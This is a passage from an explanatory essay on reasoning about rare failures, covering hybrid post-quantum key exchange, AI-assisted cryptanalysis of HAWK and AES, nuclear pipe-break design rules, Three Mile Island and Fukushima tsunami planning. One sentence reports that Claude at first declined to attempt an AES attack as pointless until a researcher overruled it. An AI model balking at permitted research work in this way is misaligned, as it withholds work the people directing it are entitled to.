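An attacker's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "real" when given the real key and when given a random one. Suppose no feasible attack has an advantage above 2^−100 against the ML-KEM half or above 2^−120 against the merging function. Then no feasible attack on the hybrid has an advantage above roughly 2^−99, even if the attacker can read every X25519 secret. The inequality holds for each component separately, so the strongest component determines the limit.

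If component 1 is the sound one, the proof starts with an attacker who holds the real session key and ends with one who holds a random string, through small changes that the attacker cannot notice.

1. Replace component 1's secret with a random one. An attacker who notices has broken component 1.
2. Replace the session key with a random string. One of the secrets feeding the merging function is now random, so an attacker who notices has broken the merging function. For technical reasons, this step also randomises the answers to some decryption requests.
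3. Restore the correct answers to those requests. An attacker who notices has again broken the merging function.
4. Put back component 1's real secret. An attacker who notices has again broken component 1.

The attacker now holds a random string in place of the session key, and everything else is unchanged from the start. Each kind of break appears twice, which gives the factor of 2. The proof never uses any property of component 2, so the conclusion holds even if component 2's assumption is false.

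TLS combines its secrets differently, and Sardar cites a separate computer-assisted proof of that method. Neither proof covers everything around the key exchange. Ivezic lists failures that affect both halves: a broken random number generator, corrupted memory, or an attacker who tricks both sides into using an older protocol. A hybrid key exchange also does not authenticate the server; a digital signature does that.

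### How much a second assumption is worth

If each scheme has a 5% chance of being broken within twenty years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both are broken in that time is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That is a twentieth of the risk of relying on one scheme.

Now suppose there is a 2% chance of a single advance that would break both schemes, and that this 2% is part of each scheme's 5%. If that advance never comes, each scheme still has about a 3.1% chance of being broken by other causes, which are independent. The chance that both are broken that way is about 0.1%, so the total is about 2.1%. This is more than eight times the figure for independent failures, but less than half the risk of one scheme alone. Further work on the separate weaknesses would hardly help, because removing them completely would only reduce the risk to 2%.

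Sardar records a disagreement about this in the debate over TLS. One side claims that if one scheme is broken with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, both are broken with probability *pq*. The other side objects that the true figure can be as high as *q*. Elliptic curves and ML-KEM rely on very different mathematics, which makes independent failures more plausible. But the same people, now using the same AI models, search for attacks on both, and a quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve scheme and could also run any quantum attack on ML-KEM.

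### Traffic recorded today

An intelligence service can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if it breaks the scheme later, even after people have stopped using it. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order from June 2026, warns that adversaries may collect American data now and decrypt it once large quantum computers are running.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the resulting deadline to an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years that it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break it. There is a problem if

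*x + y > z*

Suppose an agency must keep its personnel files secret for 15 years and needs 4 years to change its systems. The last file it sends under the old encryption goes out in year 4 and stays sensitive until year 19. If a quantum computer arrives in year 10, anyone who recorded that file can read it for nine years while it is still sensitive. The agency is safe only if the quantum computer is more than 19 years away, so it isn't enough to doubt that one will arrive in 10 years.

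Campus Cyber's *The Quantum Threat & Post Quantum Cryptography* uses similar reasoning. If a quantum computer able to break current encryption arrived in 2030, companies starting in 2024 would have six years to migrate, and a typical large company needs five to ten. Some would therefore finish too late even if their data had no value after they sent it.

Signatures are less exposed, because someone who learns to forge a server's signature in 2040 cannot impersonate that server in 2026. The Office of Management and Budget therefore wants the most important federal systems to have post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031.

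Sardar points out that an attacker can also record a session that only ML-KEM protects and wait for someone to break ML-KEM. Switching to another scheme then would protect later sessions but not the recorded ones, so a second scheme has to be in place before the first one fails.

### What happened to some of the assumptions

In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE, a post-quantum scheme with unusually small keys, in a hybrid with X25519 on real web connections. Three years later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an attack on SIKE's mathematics that needed no quantum computer. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), SIKE could be completely broken in an hour on a laptop.

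Anyone who had recorded those connections could break SIKE but would still have to break X25519 to read them. If the companies had used SIKE alone, the test would have exposed its users. However, the companies added SIKE to protect the traffic from future quantum computers, and the recordings now have no protection against those, so the hybrid left users only as safe as they had been before the test.

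In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a weakness in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK was not yet in use, but it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited, after about 60 hours of work and at a cost of roughly $100,000. This reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long for its original level of security, which removes much of its appeal.

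The same model improved the best attack of its type on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that encrypts most data once two computers share a key. The attack works on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling and doesn't affect the full AES-128, which has 10. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still requires 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which no attacker could obtain. Claude at first saw no point in trying, writing that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", but a researcher overruled it. Hardness assumptions are usually defended with the same argument, that an undiscovered weakness is improbable after so much study.

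Twenty-five years of failed attempts to break full AES are still strong evidence that it is secure. HAWK is more troubling, because 60 hours of a model's work achieved more than two years of attacks by experts. The person running the model was not an expert on this kind of cryptography. Anthropic expects models to soon find weaknesses in other ciphers that have had little scrutiny. A low estimate of the chance that a scheme will be broken needs revising if it rests on how long people have tried, because an attempt can now take so little time and expertise.

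In November Anthropic released results about the family of encryption schemes that includes ML-KEM. ML-KEM uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes the scheme faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore this structure and treat such lattices as no easier to attack than generic ones. The new algorithm, which runs on a quantum computer, exploits the structure.

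The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with *n*, the size of the structured component, than that of earlier attacks, but it is far longer when *n* is small. Suppose, using invented constants, that an old attack takes 2^*n* steps and a new one takes 2^(16(log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 256, the new attack is far slower, needing 2^1024 steps compared with 2^256 for the old one. At *n* = 4,096, it is faster, needing 2^2304 steps compared with 2^4096. ML-KEM always uses *n* = 256, and its stronger versions use more components of that size.

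The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would really take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The group expects others to improve the algorithm soon and does not know whether the improved versions will threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, because much smaller quantum computers would break the schemes they replace. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure ML-KEM uses, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind those lattices.

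The usual hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM would not help if someone made this attack practical. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and anyone who had one could already break X25519. Both halves would then fail from a common cause, despite their different mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations and wants NIST to standardise more alternatives. Against a quantum attack on structured lattices, the useful partner for ML-KEM would be another post-quantum scheme that does not use them.

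Choosing that partner is not simple either. Classic McEliece, which relies on error-correcting codes, was considered a cautious choice. Ivezic reports that on 1 October 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised against using it in new products, after researchers estimated that recovering a key would take less work than its designers had claimed. Nobody has demonstrated a practical attack on the recommended versions.

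On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, that they pose no immediate threat to the public, and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they say the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies are moving up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

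According to the statement, the weaknesses "have always existed", so the affected assumptions were already weaker than they seemed when people relied on them. Until someone identifies the affected algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether they include the older half of any particular hybrid. Under the combiner theorem, a hybrid stays secure if either the older or the post-quantum half fails, as long as the other half holds.

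### The dispute over hybrids

Governments have drawn different conclusions from the evidence. In *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA) says it is confident in ML-KEM and does not require hybrids for the military and intelligence systems it oversees. It argues that running two schemes takes more code, more testing and more negotiation between the computers at each end, and that users will have to migrate again when they drop the older one. Products fail more often because of faulty implementation or configuration than because of broken mathematics, so the effort spent on a second scheme can weaken security.

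The Office of Management and Budget calls hybrids a useful tool for managing risk but also an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", and it lets each civilian agency decide whether to use them. According to Ivezic, Australia does not recommend hybrids, and Britain accepts them as an interim measure.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2023), takes the opposite view. It considers post-quantum schemes too immature to provide security alone, and points out that researchers had recently broken several of them using ordinary computers. It wants hybrids for signatures as well as for key exchange. Germany's BSI also recommends hybrids. Under the German timeline in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC*, traditional key agreement is to be acceptable by 2032 only as part of a hybrid.

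The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein is among the most persistent advocates of hybrids. Ivezic reports that in June 2026 Bernstein recovered keys in less than a second from faulty implementations of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature scheme, and argued that using ML-DSA without an older signature scheme alongside it damages security. A month later another researcher described a flaw in the code for a version of ML-KEM in wolfSSL, a widely used software library. As in the ML-DSA case, the underlying mathematics was sound, but an attacker could recover about 98% of a reused private key with a few hundred chosen ciphertexts.

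These bugs support the NSA's point that implementation errors are the more common failure, and a second scheme does add places for bugs. But if a bug reveals only the ML-KEM secret, a sound X25519 secret still protects the exchange, which would be fully exposed if it used ML-KEM alone. The complexity argument therefore holds only if adding X25519 causes failures that defeat the whole exchange more often than it contains failures of ML-KEM. Sardar allows that an elliptic-curve bug might appear only when the two schemes are combined, but had seen no concrete evidence of one in the working group's discussion. Nadim Kobeissi's formal analysis, which Sardar quotes, found that the hybrid "strictly dominates" ML-KEM alone, although the analysis modelled the protocol rather than any implementation.

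Uri Blumenthal, a cryptographer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, raised a different objection in an exchange on the TLS mailing list (Blumenthal, 2026). He argued that the older half is meaningless for data of long-term value, because an attacker can record the traffic and break that half later with a quantum computer. For such data, a hybrid would make sense only if no quantum computer appears, somebody breaks the post-quantum half with an ordinary computer, and the older half remains unbroken.

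These are the right conditions, but together they may not be that unlikely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no quantum computer arrives while the data matters, and a 5% chance that ML-KEM falls to an ordinary computer in that time. Suppose also that X25519 is almost certain to survive unless a quantum computer arrives. The hybrid then prevents a disaster in about 2.5% of cases, which is half of all those in which ML-KEM falls this way. The benefit disappears only if the quantum computer is certain to arrive. Another participant replied that X25519, the older half of the hybrid, also guards against bugs in the meantime. Blumenthal answered that if data must stay secret beyond the arrival of a quantum computer, it matters less when in that period it leaks. But for a list of informants, ten more years of secrecy could matter a great deal.

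Hybrid key exchange adds little data. X25519 adds 32 bytes in each direction to messages of more than a thousand bytes, and Kyber's designers recommended using the scheme, which became ML-KEM, in a hybrid. The NSA is right to warn about a second migration, but that migration can wait until there is more evidence about ML-KEM, whereas nobody can add a second layer of encryption to traffic that has already been recorded.

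The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards for TLS, has specified both the hybrid and ML-KEM alone. Its steering group, the IESG, approved the hybrid as a Proposed Standard in February (*Protocol Action*, 2026). Ivezic reports that the final version recommends combining X25519 with ML-KEM-768, and that in September the IESG approved ML-KEM alone as an informational document, without a recommendation. The NSA makes an exception for IKEv2, a protocol for private networks, because the first message is too small to carry the ML-KEM key the agency requires. IKEv2 therefore runs an older key exchange first and uses it to encrypt the ML-KEM exchange that follows.

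The case for hybrids is weaker for signatures, because they take more space and time and breaking a signature scheme later does not expose old traffic. The most urgent signatures are those that devices check before installing new firmware, since the checking method may be impossible to change for the life of the device. The NSA and ANSSI nearly agree on these. The NSA prefers schemes that rely only on hash functions and have a long history of attempted attacks. ANSSI, which otherwise insists on a second scheme, makes it optional for hash-based schemes because their security depends on so few assumptions.

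## Nuclear reactors designed for a pipe break that is not expected

The rarity of a coolant pipe break offers real protection, unlike the rarity of a successful forgery under WEP, because a break is not timed to do the most damage. Regulators have nevertheless required designers to assume that the largest coolant pipe in a nuclear power plant suddenly breaks apart, which has never happened at any plant.

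The danger comes from heat that the fuel keeps producing after the reactor shuts down. Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments, and their decay produces about 7% of full power at the moment of shutdown and more than 1% an hour later. In a large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, 7% is 210 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if cooling water does not carry it away.

### From distance to design

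The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, at first relied on distance. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history of reactor risk assessment, gives the formula that its safety committee proposed under the physicist Edward Teller for the empty zone around a reactor:

*radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)*

The formula for the exclusion zone around a reactor gave a radius of 5 miles for a 250-megawatt reactor making plutonium at Hanford. A 3,000-megawatt reactor would need 17 miles, which would rule out most sites near the cities that would use the electricity.

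Designers of civilian plants turned instead to containment buildings and emergency systems. To decide what these had to withstand, they postulated "maximum credible accidents", later renamed *design-basis accidents*. Designers must build the reactor to withstand these accidents, however unlikely they think them. Engineers chose the accidents by judgement, counting a loss of outside electricity as credible but not a meteor strike. They therefore relied on an improbability argument for everything they left off the list, and needed a conditional argument, that the reactor would withstand the accident if it happened, for each accident on it.

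The AEC had little faith in numerical probabilities. Some experts refused to give any probability for its 1957 study of the worst reactor accidents. For a 1965 update, a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 10^8 and 1 in 10^16 per year. At the lower rate, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC attributed much of the error in these estimates to common-cause failures and did not publish the update.

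By the late 1960s, reactors had grown so large that a molten core might break through the containment building. The building and the emergency cooling could no longer count as separate safeguards, because if the cooling failed, the building might fail too. Whether the core would stay cool after a pipe break became a central question in licensing.

### The accident, second by second

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, water flows through the core at around 300°C, kept liquid by about 155 times atmospheric pressure. The main pipes are about 30 inches across. The analysis assumes that one of them breaks completely in two and the ends move out of line, so water pours out of both. The times below are typical of such calculations but vary between plants.

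| Time after the break | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 second | Pressure collapses and the water starts to boil. The chain reaction dies out, because it needs liquid water to slow its neutrons. |
| 1–10 seconds | Heat stored in the fuel pellets spreads into the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes around them. The cladding heats up by hundreds of degrees. |
| 10–15 seconds | Pressure drops below that of the accumulators, tanks of water under compressed nitrogen. They empty into the reactor without needing electricity, but escaping steam carries much of the water straight out of the break. |
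| 25–30 seconds | The reactor vessel is nearly empty and the core has almost no cooling. |
| 30–40 seconds | Emergency pumps are running on power from diesel generators, and water reaches the bottom of the core. |
| 40 seconds to several minutes | Water creeps up through the core, while steam and droplets cool the part above it. The cladding usually reaches its highest temperature in this period, then cools. |
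| From about 20–30 minutes | The storage tank runs low, and the pumps switch to the spilled water at the bottom of the containment building. |

The last step had a flaw that went unnoticed for years. Tests showed that fine debris from pipe insulation could clog the screens through which the pumps draw this water, according to *No Undue Risk*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975. A large break would tear the insulation loose, so the accident could disable all the pumps that were supposed to control it. The NRC has since resolved the problem at all US plants.

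### What the emergency cooling has to achieve

The AEC set its rules for emergency cooling after bitter hearings. Some tests and computer models at its own laboratories had suggested that the systems might not always work, and newspapers alleged that it had harassed employees who wanted stricter standards. The resulting regulation, 10 CFR 50.46, dates from January 1974. A calculation of the accident has to show that:

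1. the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C);
2. oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point;
3. the cladding's reaction with steam makes no more than 1% of the hydrogen that it would if all the metal around the fuel reacted;
4. the core keeps a shape that water can cool;
5. cooling continues for as long as the fuel needs it.

Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat. The metal also becomes brittle and may shatter when cold water reaches it. The AEC accepted that some tubes would balloon and burst, but wanted the pellets to stay in their separate rods instead of collapsing into a heap that water could not cool.

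Besides the pipe break, designers must assume that outside power fails and that the emergency equipment suffers its most damaging single failure, which might be a diesel generator that does not start. This *single-failure criterion* in effect requires at least two sets of equipment, each able to do the job alone. Several components disabled by one event count as a single failure under the criterion, so on paper it covers common causes, but designers can only allow for events that somebody has thought of.

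The calculation is deliberately pessimistic in other ways. Under Appendix K, the part of the regulations that sets out the original method, analysts must assume that the reactor starts at 102% of its licensed power and that decay heat is 20% above the 1971 standard estimate. They must treat emergency water that arrives while steam is still rushing out as lost. When water rises through the core by less than an inch a second, they can assume only steam cooling above it. Since 1988, plants have been allowed to use a realistic model instead, if it shows with high probability, which the NRC takes to mean 95%, that the core stays within the limits.

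The criteria were strict enough that some manufacturers redesigned their fuel and one utility closed an old plant. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Idaho National Laboratory simulated pipe breaks on LOFT, a small working reactor built for the purpose. The emergency cooling worked, and the cladding stayed well below the temperatures the pessimistic methods predicted.

The pessimism also helped with a problem the AEC did not know about. In the early 1980s, experiments showed that used fuel could crumble during the accident and settle into the ballooned part of a rod, concentrating heat there. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, the agency checked whether this undermined its safety analyses and found that the known pessimism in Appendix K would more than offset the extra heat.

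Later discoveries were harder to accommodate. In 2006, researchers at Norway's Halden reactor tested a piece of fuel that had produced far more energy than US limits allow. More than 40% of it had turned almost to powder, and a large amount escaped through the burst cladding. Other research showed that hydrogen absorbed in normal operation can make cladding brittle even within the 2,200°F and 17% limits. The NRC now checks every year that plants are still safe despite this. The conditional argument had therefore relied for decades on an incomplete understanding of the fuel, which no estimate of how often pipes break would have revealed.

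### How rare the break is

The NRC's main estimate of break frequency comes from a 2008 report, NUREG-1829. Because there were no large breaks to count, the agency used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining specialists' judgements. The panel's cautious (95th-percentile) estimate for pressurised-water reactors was that breaks at least 6 to 10 inches wide happen about once in 100,000 years of reactor operation. In boiling-water reactors, the other common type, the same frequency corresponded to breaks of 13 to 20 inches. For the largest category in pressurised-water reactors, about 31 inches, the mean estimate was roughly 3 breaks in 100 million years of reactor operation.

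Experience alone cannot support a figure that low. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years without such a break. If the true rate were 1 in 6,700, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time:

*(1 − 1/6,700)^20,000 ≈ 0.05*

The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than that. The panel's mean is about 5,000 times lower because of what engineers know about how pipes crack. For the largest breaks, the panel's high estimate was more than 1,000 times its low estimate.

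The NRC recently rechecked the work by simulating the growth of cracks over 80 years of operation, consulting two members of the original panel, and comparing cracks and leaks since 2005 with those from 1970 to 2004. The newer record gave lower estimates for large breaks. A separate study of earthquakes found that one would break a pipe directly only if the earthquake was a rare one and the pipe already had a very large crack, about 30% of the way through the wall and 145 degrees around the pipe.

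These estimates describe typical plants, so an unusual one could be worse. They also depend on inspectors continuing to examine the welds about once every ten years. Industry groups are trying to reduce inspections, but the NRC says the effect of longer intervals is unknown.

### The case for relaxing the requirement

Engineers who think a full break is too unlikely to design for often cite *leak-before-break*. In a tough steel pipe, a crack should grow through the wall and leak detectably well before it is long enough to sever the pipe, which gives operators time to shut down the reactor. A typical analysis must show that a crack leaking at ten times the smallest rate the instruments can detect is at most half as long as one that would rupture the pipe.

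In the 1980s the NRC accepted this reasoning for some purposes. A plant that could show a rupture was extremely unlikely no longer needed massive steel restraints to stop a broken pipe from whipping around, and removing them made the pipes easier to inspect. But the NRC still required emergency cooling and containment to be designed for the full break. The difference makes some sense, because a mistake about the pipe would be far more serious if the plant had no adequate way to cool the core.

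Leak-before-break also depends on someone acting on the leak. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a small leak continued for years and corroded deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel before workers discovered the damage in 2002.

Relaxing the rule might improve safety as well as save money. A vessel that empties in half a minute requires diesel generators that start within seconds, and repeated fast starts wear them out. A plant designed around smaller breaks could start its generators more gently and adjust its systems for more likely accidents. But it could also use the freed margin to run at higher power, which might increase the risk.

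The NRC proposed an optional alternative, called 50.46a, in 2005 and issued a revised version, *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements*, in 2009. Its staff sent the commissioners a draft final rule in 2010 but withdrew it in 2012, while the agency was reviewing its rules after the Fukushima accident. The NRC dropped the project in 2016.

The idea returned in April 2024, when the commissioners told their staff to consider the 2010 draft alongside the newer research on brittle cladding and crumbling fuel. A May 2025 executive order added pressure by directing the NRC to focus on "credible, realistic risks". Late that year, NRC staff drafted guidance under which designers would not have to assume a break at every conceivable location. The July 2026 proposal goes further by reviving 50.46a. It sets a "transition break size", which for pressurised-water reactors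 is the largest pipe connected to the main loop, typically with an inside diameter of 10 to 11 inches. A full break of a 30-inch pipe, open at both ends, has about 15 times the area of a transition-size break.

For breaks below the transition size, emergency cooling requirements would stay as strict as they are now. Larger breaks would become "beyond design basis", but plants would still have to keep the core coolable after a full break of the largest pipe. To show this, they could use realistic values without an allowance for uncertainty, assume that outside power stays on and no emergency equipment fails, and rely on equipment that does not meet the strictest standards. In return, plants would have to show that the estimates apply to them, inspect a sample of the large welds and keep any increase in risk small.

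The proposal therefore keeps the conditional argument but gives it less margin. It is stricter than the general thresholds described in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Those thresholds would normally let plants ignore events rarer than 1 in a million per reactor-year. The full break is estimated to be rarer than that, but 50.46a would still require plants to deal with it.

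Dropping the extra failures is reasonable if they are independent of the break. If a break has a 1 in 10 million chance and a diesel generator fails to start 1 time in 100, the chance of both is about 1 in a billion. But an earthquake could cause the break and the other failures together. The NRC expects that an earthquake strong enough to bring down the supports of the main piping would also damage several sets of emergency equipment, or break several pipes. The existing rule does not cover that case either, since it assumes only one equipment failure in addition to the break and the loss of outside power.

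The treatment of crumbling fuel is more debatable. The NRC expects the relaxed calculation to predict little or no escaping fuel after a large break, which would let plants use fuel for longer without first proving that escaped fragments stay cool. Realistic models may well be more accurate, but the old margins absorbed one effect that was unknown when the AEC set them, and smaller margins will absorb less of whatever researchers discover next.

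The proposal was open for comment until 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). At the end of October, the NRC finalised a separate rule on reusing data from government test reactors, its first major change to reactor rules under the executive order (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026).

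### A small leak at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to cool the reactor's coolant failed at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as intended. Backup pumps started, but valves left closed after maintenance blocked their water. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed.

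Coolant was now escaping through an opening far smaller than a main pipe. The emergency cooling started automatically and could have replaced the lost water, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system was too full and cut the flow. About an hour later, steam in the coolant made the main pumps vibrate, so the operators began shutting them down, and around half of the core melted.

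A small leak, such as one from a stuck valve, is in some ways harder to handle than a 30-inch break, even for a system designed for the larger break. After a large break, the pressure falls at once, cooling water can pour in, and operators can tell what has happened. A small leak can keep the pressure high and the instrument readings confusing for hours, during which the outcome depends on the operators. The large break was the worst case for the rate of water loss, but not for how long the accident lasted or how easily operators could misunderstand it.

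Nearly half of the zirconium reacted with steam, compared with the 1% limit in the pipe-break calculation. The hydrogen burned inside the containment building about ten hours into the accident. The building was designed to withstand a large pipe break, and it held. People outside received no significant dose of radiation. Designing for the large break had left the plant vulnerable to this accident, but it also helped to limit the harm.

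A warning had come in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and the operators there also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time.

### Adding up the ways to fail

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) had already suggested that small leaks deserved more attention. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led more than 50 AEC staff and contractors in the first full *probabilistic risk assessment* of nuclear reactors. Analysts use this method to work out what can go wrong, how likely each sequence of events is, and what would follow.

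Analysts begin with a fault, such as a leak, and trace what happens if each safeguard works or fails. To estimate how often a safeguard fails, they draw a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the failure down into combinations of smaller ones. If either of two rare faults would stop a pump, the probability that it stops is roughly the sum of their probabilities, while the probability that two independent pumps both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities.

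Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large break happens once in a million reactor-years and emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100. Suppose also that a small leak happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that the equipment then fails 1 time in 1,000 and operators wrongly turn it off 1 time in 100.

*large break: 1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million*

*small leak: 1/1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/100) ≈ 1 in 90,000*

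The small leak accounts for over 99.9% of this risk. A perfect defence against the large break would barely reduce it, while training that halved the operators' errors would cut it by about 45%. The single-failure criterion cannot show this, because it treats a pump that fails once in ten tries the same as one that fails once in 10,000, and ignores how often operators make mistakes.

Rasmussen's team found that small leaks mattered much more than people had thought, and large breaks less. But the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, presented the early results as reassuring and compared the odds of a major accident to those of drawing four of a kind at poker twice. In 1978 reviewers led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the study's methods but concluded that it had understated its uncertainties and that its executive summary was misleading. They also criticised how it handled fires, earthquakes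 and human error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island.

The study's ranking of accidents proved more useful than its total. Decades later, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, said the study had missed no important accident sequence, and Bartel reports that he judged the frequencies "more or less right". That is encouraging, but no one could have known it in 1975, and the 1965 estimates show that the same kind of calculation can be badly wrong when it misses common causes.

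A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed that the fixed rules did not guard against such causes either. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set insulation alight, and the fire damaged hundreds of cables serving safety equipment. Having separate pumps helped little because their cables burned together. Risk assessments can include fires like this once somebody has mapped the cables. The NRC began research on fire, earthquakes and human error to fill the gaps that Lewis's group had found.

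The NRC endorsed wider use of probabilistic assessment in 1995 and issued guidance in 1998 on using it to judge changes to plants, but the older rules remain. They give designers a definite test, and inspectors can check whether a plant meets it. A lower estimate of how often pipes break does not help a plant pass. Probabilistic assessment is better for finding combinations of small failures and deciding which repairs are worth the money, but its totals include only the accidents that analysts have identified.

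Part of the 2026 proposal would let plants use these assessments to make more changes without prior approval. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a change would have to add less than 1 in 2 million per reactor-year to the chance of core damage, and preserve adequate safety margins and layers of protection. The committee supports the proposal but warns that removing fixed requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities. For instance, it notes that the special rules for some multiple failures came from experience with water-cooled reactors and may not be enough for new designs.

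One of those rules concerns a plant that loses both outside power and its backup generators. The Reactor Safety Study had identified this as another important route to a meltdown, but the NRC did not require plants to prepare for it until 1988.

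## The Fukushima tsunami, judged too unlikely to design for

Japan had no such rule in 2011. Under its Nuclear Safety Commission's design guidelines, engineers did not need to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current (AC) power, on the assumption that workers could repair the power lines or the backup generators in time. According to the NRC, American regulators had also once considered it "incredible" that a plant would lose both at once.

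On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused that loss at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's north-east coast, and three of the reactors melted down. Three years earlier the owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated that a tsunami about as high as the one that struck was possible, but it left the plant's defences almost unchanged while outside experts reviewed the assumptions.

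### How high a wave TEPCO planned for

When TEPCO ordered the first reactor in 1966, its designers based the tsunami height on a wave that had crossed the Pacific after the 1960 earthquake in Chile and reached 3.1 metres at the nearby port of Onahama. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, wrote in its 2015 report on the accident that nobody had records of high tsunamis at the site or of earthquakes just offshore, and that the designers took this lack of data as support for the low figure. But a few centuries of written records can easily miss an event that happens once in a thousand years.

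In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights, which gave 5.4 to 5.7 metres for the plant. The method assumed that no tsunami-causing earthquake would occur off Fukushima along the Japan Trench, where one of the Earth's plates slides beneath another. Five months later, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that such an earthquake, of about magnitude 8, could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima.

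TEPCO's civil engineers decided to adopt the government's assessment around December 2007, while checking the plant against new earthquake guidelines. In spring 2008, a contractor calculated from that assessment that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, according to court records described in *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026). The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the sea.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height | What TEPCO did |
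|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from Chile, 1960 | 3.1 m | Used it as the design height |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method | 5.4–5.7 m | Raised pumps and did some waterproofing |
| 2008 | Government assessment of 2002 | up to 15.7 m | Asked for a review |
| 2008 | Reconstruction of the 869 tsunami | about 9 m | Asked for a review and surveyed sediment |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer sea-floor and tide data | up to 6.1 m | Raised pump motors |
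| 11 March 2011 | Actual tsunami | 14–15 m | |

### The decision to wait

The civil engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to examine the government's assessment, and to keep the existing design height until the society reported. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, later testified that he "lost heart". Takao's manager saw the decision as buying time. A colleague expected the society to confirm the danger, because he knew of no technical grounds for rejecting it. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager, had thought it unrealistic to prepare for a 15.7-metre tsunami, but he admitted to prosecutors that there had been no particular scientific basis for overruling the engineers.

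A second piece of evidence was the Jogan tsunami, which struck the same coast in 869. In 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO a draft paper on it. From his work, TEPCO calculated a wave lower than the main buildings but high enough to swamp the pumps on the shore. In his final paper, Satake called for more surveys to settle where the tsunami had started. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, sourced from TEPCO, the company referred this question to the society too, then searched for sediment the tsunami had left. In January 2011 it reported finding none in southern Fukushima prefecture.

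The government was then preparing a new edition of its assessment. The draft warned that huge tsunamis had struck the coast from Miyagi to central Fukushima several times. At a meeting on 3 March 2011, TEPCO asked officials to change wording that could suggest earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly. A revised draft on 8 March, three days before the earthquake, added that there was too little data to tell whether they had.

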